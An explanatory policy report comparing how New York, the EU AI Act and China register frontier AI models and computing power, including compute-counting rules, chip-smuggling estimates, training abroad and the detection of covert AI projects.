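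New York's statute is harder to remove than the executive order, which Trump revoked with a signature, but Congress could still override it or a court could strike it down. Under the act, DIGIT may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. The act has no similar provision for registration, so if the federal government creates its own register, developers would have to file with both unless Congress or New York changes the law.

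## The European Union's notification rule and models that change

The European Union's AI Act makes developers declare individual models, while New York registers companies. The Act also has no revenue test like New York's. If Hollin, the invented company with no revenue, offered its 2 × 10^26 FLOP model to Europeans, even for free, it would have to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive.

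### Notification, contest and designation

The Act divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of upper-tier models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name.

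The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep monitoring the total, because later training may push it over the threshold. The Commission could therefore learn of a model months before its release, whereas the register that McKernon and colleagues proposed would not give such early notice.

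A provider can argue in its notice that the model is an exception, but it must prove that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because it considers a dangerous model dangerous even with good safeguards. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end if it accepts the argument, though the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

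The Commission can also classify a model without a notice, a step the Act calls designation. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

| Route into the upper tier | Who starts it | When the extra duties begin |
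|---|---|---|
| Notification | The provider | When the model meets the condition |
| Designation after a missed notice | The Commission | When the model met the condition, even if that was long ago |
| Designation on other criteria, such as capabilities | The Commission, alone or after an alert | When the Commission informs the provider |

A provider that fails to notify risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than New York's fines.

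### The list and the first enforcement steps

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one. In late October 2026 its page on Article 52 linked to the guidelines but not to a list. Outsiders therefore don't know which models the Commission has classified, or how many. The Commission has had time to start a list, because it could classify models from 2 August 2025 and expected the first notices within two weeks.

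The public list of companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But it names companies rather than models, and a company can sign even if it has no systemic-risk model.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI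 Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Arab 48 reports that some Chinese companies received requests and that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies in October, though it says those replies concerned safety and security. The Commission has not published the recipients' names, and a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

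The second set of requests suggests that the AI Office keeps its own census, because these companies hadn't come forward and the office must have identified them from other sources. But the requests concern duties that apply to all general-purpose models, from about 10^23 FLOP, so they are little evidence of how many notices are missing at 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders also can't calculate a compliance rate for the training-data summaries without knowing how many companies should have published one.

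Insiders may help the office find models that nobody has declared. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and others with professional links to a provider can anonymously report the provider. Businesses that build on another company's model have a separate channel, but it covers only breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and the duty to notify is in Article 52. A business could still complain that the provider of an unnotified model had skipped the risk assessment required by Article 55.

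### Comparing the notices with Epoch AI's list

The obvious test of the EU's register is to compare it with Epoch AI's census, which found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP up to mid-2025. Suppose the Commission had received 40 notices and 27 of them were for models on Epoch AI's list. The notices would cover 82% of that list, and the capture-recapture formula would give a total of 40 × 33 / 27, or about 49 models. For the reasons given earlier, that would be a lower bound.

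Outsiders know that Epoch AI counted 33 models, but they don't know the number of notices or the overlap, so they can't calculate either figure. The number of notices alone would be useful if it was low. If the Commission had received only 20, at least 13 of the 33 models would be missing from the register.

Some of those 13 might be missing for good reasons. Nearly every model on Epoch AI's list was released before 2 August 2025, and the Act gives providers of models that were on the EU market by then until 2 August 2027 to comply. This transition period appears to cover the duty to notify. A fair comparison would therefore need a newer census, limited to models released since August 2025. It would also have to exclude models that aren't available in the EU, such as one that a Chinese company has filed with its own government and offers only in China. The "speculative" entries would need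 careful treatment too, because some of them may be below the threshold.

Deciding what counts as one model would be less trouble than usual because the European Commission, like Epoch AI, doesn't count further-trained variants separately. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run and treats anything the same developer later builds on that run as the same model.

### What counts as training compute

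The general rule is that a provider must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, from the main run to fine-tuning. The guidelines give two ways to estimate it. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The other, for a typical large language model, uses the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

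Suppose Tarnfield, the invented company with four training runs, trains a new model with 200 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. The company also has an older, larger model write practice problems and solutions, and trains the new model on the best tenth of them, which is a form of distillation. Finally, it improves the new model by reinforcement learning.

| Use of compute | FLOP | Does it count? |
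|---|---|---|
| Main training run: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the practice problems, including the nine tenths thrown away | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes, if Tarnfield keeps the data private |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.9 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the older model | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Experiments that failed | 8 × 10^23 | No |
| Safety tests | 2 × 10^23 | No |

The total is 1.06 × 10^25, so Tarnfield must notify the Commission. If it published the practice problems, the compute used to generate them would no longer count, and the total would fall to 9.1 × 10^24, below the threshold. The Commission makes this exception because nobody may be able to distinguish published synthetic data from other public text. The exception shows how much the total for the same model depends on the counting rules, though few companies would give valuable data to their competitors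 just to avoid notifying the Commission.

The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, so some models slightly above the threshold will be missing even if everyone follows the rules. Outsiders have much less information. With Epoch AI's average error of a factor of 2.2, an estimate for Tarnfield's model could be anywhere between 4.8 × 10^24 and 2.3 × 10^25.

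### When a newer model uses less compute

A developer's newest model may take less training compute than an earlier one. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

In a hypothetical example, an older model has a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, so its main training run takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its successor has 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, so its main run takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then uses another 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 5 × 10^25. The newer model took less than half as much compute to train as the older one, but it may be better at mathematics and programming because of the extra reinforcement learning, and it costs less to run.

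Both models are well above 10^25, so the developer would have to notify the Commission of both. If the threshold were 10^26, only the older and possibly weaker one would qualify. A researcher also couldn't assume that a model is above the threshold just because its predecessor was.

If a developer keeps training a model that it has already declared, the result is legally the same model, and the developer doesn't have to notify the Commission again. The model's entry in the register could therefore stay the same while the model gains abilities it didn't have when the developer declared it. The Act addresses such changes by requiring the developer to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. That protects the public if the developer does it well, but a reader of the published list wouldn't learn of the change.

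### Distillation and modification by other companies

Tarnfield's older model took almost six times as much compute as the new one, but none of that compute counted toward the new model's total, because the guidelines exclude the training of any "parent" model used in distillation. The exclusion makes some sense, since Tarnfield would otherwise count the same training run again for every small model distilled from it. But a distilled model can have much of its parent's ability with a fraction of the compute. If Tarnfield had trained the new model on 3 trillion tokens, its total would have been 7 × 10^24, and the Commission would have received no notice of it, however well it performed.

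Under a separate European Commission test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that companies will exceed only in exceptional circumstances. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission.

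The one-third test leaves a gap just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The second company used only 31% as much compute as the first, so it normally doesn't count as the provider, and the first company's model never reached the threshold. On a plain reading, neither has to notify. This can happen only if the original model was trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The one-third figure is an indicative criterion, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant enough to make the second company responsible.

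The threshold also changes if the second company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original took 6 × 10^25, a company that knew this could use up to 2 × 10^25 without becoming the provider, which is six times the default threshold. Whether the second company has to notify can therefore depend on whether the first discloses its compute.

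A developer outside Europe can also rule out use of its model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. It would have to notify the Commission about a model it didn't train, and it might not know how much compute the training used.

### Compute at use, and models kept inside a company

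The compute a model uses to answer questions doesn't count towards the threshold. If Ansari is right about how far it can replace training compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, could be as capable as many models in the upper tier. The Commission would have to notice its performance and designate it.

Models that a company uses only internally may fall outside the rule, because the Act's duties apply to providers, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In its guidelines, the European Commission narrows this gap by treating internal use as placing on the market if the model runs processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.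 This would cover a bank's private model for deciding on loans to Europeans, but probably not a model that only helps a laboratory's researchers design their next model.

The parent model in distillation is a difficult intermediate case. Suppose Tarnfield had never released its older model and had used it only to write practice problems for the new one. One could argue that this use was essential to a product or that it was development work. If it was development work, the register would include the new model but not the much larger one that helped train it, and readers could not tell from the new model's compute figure that the larger model existed.

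Even the notice before training depends on the developer's plans. The guidelines call for it when a company trains a model "with a view to placing it on the market". A company that says it has no such plans doesn't have to file, and officials can hardly check its intentions. If it later changes its mind, it has to notify them then. Hollin could therefore stay off the EU's register as easily as New York's by keeping its model for its own staff.

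Limited releases fall between internal use and full publication. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but had no access to the model, while Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it. Under the Act's definition, supplying a model to a single business for use in the EU could place it on the market, but supplying it only to American companies would not.

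The Commission couldn't yet compel an evaluation of Mythos, because its powers began only that August. A missing entry wasn't the problem, since the Commission and the public already knew about the model. The Commission is now working out how to use its new powers. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of systemic-risk models, which presumably means testing by evaluators who work inside the company.

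### Whether to raise the threshold

Critics of the 10^25 threshold mostly complain that it is out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that training compute for the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that matched the largest models in 2023 would be 64 times too low three years later. The paper also cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for doing so.

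The number of models above the threshold is growing quickly. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler could name only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported exceeding it, along with a few others that had probably exceeded it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models by the end of 2028. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That would be about four models for each member of the unit, although not every model would be available in the EU.

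Raising the threshold to 10^26 might help only temporarily. Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its researchers projected the size of the largest training run from trends in spending, chip prices and training time, then assumed other models would be spread out below it roughly as they had been since 2010. Their slowest scenario gives 61 models by 2030 and their fastest 528. They lowered the assumed spending in two of the three scenarios because the training runs would have needed an implausible amount of electricity. The forecast predates GPT-5. If more developers improve smaller models by reinforcement learning, fewer models will exceed 10^26 than the trend suggests, and the count will be a less reliable guide to how many are dangerous.

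France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also support a revision (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to revising the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

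The Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but defends it as a single number that combines a model's size with the amount of its training data and that developers can estimate fairly easily. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter, which fits the EU's system well because a provider can contest the classification of a weak model and the Commission can designate a strong one below the threshold. The standard for "most advanced" also rises as models improve, so a provider whose model is just above 10^25 should find it easier each year to win an exemption.

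This defence is convincing for models on sale, because if a distilled model does unusually well on public tests, someone on the scientific panel will probably notice. The defence is weaker for models with few outside users, since the Commission can designate only models it knows about. Changing the threshold wouldn't help with purely internal models, because they are outside the rule regardless of their compute.

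According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission's plans for 2026, set out in an internal note, prioritise the review of the compute threshold and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. The opposite order seems safer, because if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would need those criteria to decide which models between 10^25 and 10^26 it should still designate.

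## China: registered services, smuggled chips and training abroad

China has required companies to file details of some AI services since March 2022, well before New York or the European Union had similar rules. The duty depends mainly on who can use a service. A company must file a chatbot open to the Chinese public however little compute its model took, but it need not file a much larger model that only its own staff use.

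### Filing a service

The oldest of these rules, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, cover software that recommends, ranks, filters or generates content. Providers must file if their service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it could influence what many people think or help them to organise. They have ten working days from launch to submit their name, the type of service and algorithm, a self-assessment and a description for the public. Rules from January 2023 on synthetic text, images and sound extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology for someone else's service, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) explained.

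China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. If such a service meets the public-opinion test, its provider needs a security assessment and a filing. Qian reports in *China's AI Landscape* that developers must file these models before launch and that the review usually takes two to five months.

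The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, runs two procedures for generative AI. A company that offers its own model needs a *filing*, while one whose product calls an already filed model needs only a *registration*.

| | Filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it | Provincial officials, then national ones | Local officials |
| Security assessment report | Required | Not required |
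| Total on 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| Total on 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and those for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

According to Guangzhou's official guide for companies, a company's filing describes its model, training data and content controls, and includes its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials receive accounts that let them use the model with and without its extra content filters. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model, and then national officials do the same.

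Officials can therefore try a model before the public does, which neither New York's form nor the EU's notice provides for. But they look mainly for banned content, and the guide's list of documents doesn't mention training compute or where the training took place. The Interim Measures let officials ask about the source and size of the training data during an inspection.

China has published no equivalent of the EU's one-third test for modified models, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, so a company that fine-tunes a filed model may not know which procedure applies.

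### Missing models and repeated entries

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore do not cover internal research models, military systems, products sold only abroad, or finished but unreleased models. The register can omit all of these and still be complete under its own rules.

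The list can also omit the newest version of a famous model. Qian examined more than 6,000 records in China's filing systems, up to November 2025, and found that they generally list families of models rather than individual versions. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share one entry, as do the many versions of Alibaba's Qwen. If DeepSeek trained a successor with ten times the compute, the list would probably not change.

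Other developers have several entries. Qian counted seven models from the technology group Inspur, five from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. One model can also appear several times across the systems. If Tarnfield, the invented company with four training runs, were Chinese, it might file its chat service under the generative-AI rules. It might then file the underlying algorithm twice, once as a service provider and once as a supplier to other firms that build on it. If two of those firms registered their own products, one training run would have produced five entries.

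ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) warns that the totals for registered services equal neither the number of models nor the number of companies. Official counts of companies also vary widely. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, put the number of Chinese AI companies at more than 6,600 in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* gives an official count for the same month of 10,740, including robotics companies. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) cites the market regulator's figure of 55,000 *new* generative-AI companies in six months. Many of these probably do no more than mention AI in their business registration.

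The number of services that should have filed but didn't is unknown. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against illegal AI products and made missing filings one of its first priorities. By July it had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. That figure covers every kind of violation, including banned content.

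If 5% of the 14,000 products, or 700, lacked a required entry, the two lists were at most 67% complete at the end of April, when they had 1,398 entries between them. If the share was 1%, they were at most 91% complete. The regulator could settle this by publishing the actual number. The campaign probably accounts for some of the growth in the totals since April.

### The official total of 1,882 exaflops

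China's government also publishes a national total for AI computing capacity, unlike the US government. On 21 April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, said capacity had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026)). An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.

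The figure means little without the number format, because a chip performs many more operations a second on short numbers than on long ones. CGTN (2026) gives the format as FP16, or 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second in that format, so

1,882 × 10^18 / (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 1.9 million H100s.

This assumes the ministry adds up the ordinary peak speeds of the chips. Chip makers also advertise a speed twice as high, for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. If the ministry used the higher speed, the total would be only about 950,000 H100s.

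The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the ministry's total with China's share of the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. A ratio of 6,000 implies that the ranked Chinese machines total about 0.3 exaflops. But the Top500 uses speeds measured in a test on 64-bit numbers, while the ministry's total appears to be a theoretical peak. The ranking also includes only individual machines whose owners submit results, and China has stopped submitting results for its most advanced machines.

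The Star adds that the Chinese total would fall to roughly 120 to 230 exaflops by the Top500's standard. It doesn't explain the conversion, but the low end is about right for H100s, which are some 15 times slower on 64-bit numbers. Even the low end is much too high for other chips such as Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, which is about 150 times slower. Many AI chips are so bad at 64-bit arithmetic that their owners would have no reason to enter the ranking.

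The Top500 is also a poor measure of American AI capacity. The top system on its November 2025 list, the US government's El Capitan, reached about 1.8 exaflops. By Epoch AI's estimate, the chips at a single site, Stargate Abilene in Texas, can perform about 500 exaflops in the 16-bit format, which is more than a quarter of China's stated total. The ratio of 6,000 is therefore weak evidence that China has a hidden stock of computers.

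Official totals from different dates are easier to compare with one another. The table uses the April figure and totals from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) and the Digital China Summit (2026).

| Date | Exaflops | Equivalent in H100s, if all are 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Announced August 2025 | 780 | 0.8 million |
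| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| Announced July 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |

The total doubled in the last months of 2025, then grew by only 18% in the next three months. Chinese companies may have opened many data centres that autumn, but officials may also have started counting ones they had previously left out. Such choices also affected an earlier total, in CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*. That total excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and its estimate for general-purpose computing covers only servers.

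The end-of-2025 total can be checked against Epoch AI's estimates. These attribute 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Chinese companies at that date from legal imports and domestic production, plus another 660,000 from smuggling. The sum is 1.78 million, only about 10% more than the 1.6 million implied by the official figure. The match is encouraging but may be partly luck, because the official total may include older chips that Epoch AI doesn't count, and owners may not have reported all their smuggled chips.

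The Chinese state knows much more about this hardware than it publishes. By the end of March 2026, a national platform that monitors and allocates computing power was connected to 1,370 of the 1,882 exaflops, or 73%. Officials could use it to see which centres are busy. Outsiders get only a national total, and Epoch AI had found only three Chinese sites for its list of data centres.

### How many chips were smuggled

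The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Official Chinese totals don't separate chips that arrived legally from those smuggled in breach of these rules, and selling the smuggled chips isn't illegal in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world total and 37% of China's.

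The evidence consists of indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Together they allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for 89% of this:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, though other passages suggest that most of the rest went there too.
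- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are worth about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They may not have gone to China.

Most of these allegations have not been proven in court, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro chips, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It reduces the total by about 20% to allow for inaccurate reporting, then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks has been discovered (25% in its central estimate).

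A calculation with middle values comes close to the result. Three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed ones and all of the ten smaller cases make about 192,000 H100-equivalents. Reducing this by 20% leaves about 154,000. Then:

- if 80% of smuggling has come to light, the total is about 190,000;
- if 25% has, it is about 610,000;
- if 10% has, it is about 1.5 million.

Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with random values for each input. The median result was 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

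Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier deals. That is a reasonable argument for assuming a higher rate than for drug smuggling, for example, but it doesn't help to choose between 20% and 60%. The report's main text gives a plausible range of 10–80% for the detection rate, while a note gives 10–60%.

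Epoch AI bases a separate estimate on the market inside China, where reporters have counted sellers and asked about their orders. It multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one handles in a year, then allows for chips that never pass through this market. If 75 sellers averaged 2,000 chips each and handled 82% of the trade, for example, about 183,000 chips would have entered China that year. Epoch AI uses very wide ranges rather than single figures, such as about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. Its cumulative estimate has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

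Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the first. The combined range starts at 290,000, which is higher than the low end of either method's range, because independent errors rarely push both results down together. But the errors may not be independent. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, often because one article described the whole chain from supplier to buyer. The combined range is therefore probably too narrow.

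Other researchers have published similar estimates, but these are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (CNAS (2025)). Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market model from the same work.

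Trade records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case. That fits the estimate, though customs records also differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing through a third country.

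Nvidia told the Financial Times in 2025 that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the same and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him, as Quartz reported. The Supermicro indictment has since weakened Huang's argument, because prosecutors allege that large numbers of complete servers reached China.

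Even the upper estimate of smuggled chips is small compared with the world's stock, so ordinary errors in counting that stock can hide the smuggling. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected its ownership data after finding that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. This had added about a million H100-equivalents to the world total, more than Epoch's central estimate for all smuggled chips.

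### Developer, hardware and legal home

Chinese developers can rent chips abroad instead of using smuggled ones. US rules generally permit this, with some restrictions on the customer and the purpose. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate doesn't include chips rented this way. In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were training their newest language models in data centres in Southeast Asia. They typically leased the capacity from non-Chinese companies.

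Nobody has a good figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent in this way. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a limit on what could be available to them, so the true number is probably far lower. But even the lower figure is slightly larger than Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling.

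ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including an allowance for foreign cloud capacity. A second estimate, based on the workload of Chinese AI services, came to 2.8 million. Its author called it partly guesswork and had already seen the first result, so the close match is weak evidence.

Alibaba's case involves three jurisdictions. Its headquarters are in Hangzhou, its rented chips are in Southeast Asia, and its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Suppose that it trains a new Qwen model in Malaysia with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it worldwide. The main lists would treat it like this:

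| List | Result |
|---|---|
| China's filing system | Covers Qwen because the Chinese public can use it, but the new version probably adds no entry |
| The EU's notifications | Alibaba must notify the European Commission of the model if it offers it in the EU |
| New York's register | No entry on account of this model, because it is below 10^26 FLOP |
| Epoch AI's count of models | Included, if the researchers can estimate its compute |
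| Epoch AI's list of data centres | May include the site, but perhaps not the tenant |
| China's official computing total | Presumably excludes the chips, because they are abroad |

The model could be on three of these lists and the building on a fourth, with nothing to connect them. This can mislead analysts as well as regulators. An analyst who compared Chinese models with the chips inside China would conclude that Chinese developers need less computing power than they do.

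A company can also move its legal home. Manus, which makes AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, was founded by Chinese entrepreneurs and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. It cut staff in China and stopped serving users there, so its product no longer met the Chinese register's test of serving the public in China. Manus wouldn't have been on a register of large training runs either, because it relied on other companies' models, including some from the American company Anthropic.

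Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, after the move, and China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. A register that recorded only a company's current address would have missed Manus's connection to China. New York's form covers a private company's owners over the past five years, but not its former headquarters.

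Cloud providers know who pays them, so they are the obvious source for the missing link between developer and hardware. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how Chinese companies use American computing power unless providers have to check their customers and report on them. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to propose such a rule for American providers. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet (Merits & Tree). Officials could learn about a Chinese developer's use of an American cloud through either measure, but it would be hard to apply either one to a Malaysian company that had bought its chips outright and rented them to Alibaba.

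### Tracking where chips are

Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, is a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 that would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds later, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. The nearest part of mainland China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply this quickly, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since either distance or a congested network could have delayed it.

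In a case like Megaspeed's, this would let investigators learn which of the 136,000 chips had stopped replying, and when, without visiting every site. They still wouldn't know where those chips were, or whether the owner had moved, unplugged or discarded them. The check also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, and it can't easily be added to every chip already sold. It wouldn't cover Chinese-made chips.

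Both governments could also make tracking harder to introduce. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had security flaws, citing calls in the United States for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors that allow remote control. It has since developed optional software that lets data-centre operators locate their own chips. Foreign customers can accept an optional tool more easily, but an operator that wants to hide chips won't install it.

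Even perfect chip tracking would change little for training abroad, because it would only confirm that the chips Alibaba rents in Malaysia are where their owner said they would be.

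## Estimates of whether a secret AI project would be found

The owner of a covert AI project hides it from a register or from an agreement's inspectors. Alibaba's rented data centres, by contrast, may be missing from several lists, but their landlords and chip suppliers know about them. As with secret nuclear programmes, nobody knows how often a search would find a covert project. Researchers have instead estimated how small a data centre must be to avoid standing out, how many chips a government could divert, and how many people would have to keep the secret.

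### Where the evidence would come from

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI internationally. Six would use satellite images to look for hidden facilities, five would use electricity records and five would protect whistleblowers. Two include no way of finding hidden facilities and deal only with known sites and new chips.

| Source | What it could reveal | Main limitation |
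|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment, generators | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Electricity records | A heavy load that hardly changes between day and night | Some factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads |
| Supplier records | Who bought chips, and how many | The buyer may have moved or resold them |
| Inspections | What is inside a building | Inspectors need an address and permission to enter |
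| Intelligence | Messages, payments, recruitment | An agency may not want to show others its evidence |
| Whistleblowers | The project's existence and purpose | Someone has to be willing to talk |

Satellites need no cooperation from the country they observe, whereas getting electricity records usually requires help from the local utility. Seismic and acoustic sensors might detect the vibration of cooling equipment, even underground, but only from nearby. They can therefore help confirm a suspicion about a site but are of little use for searching a whole country.

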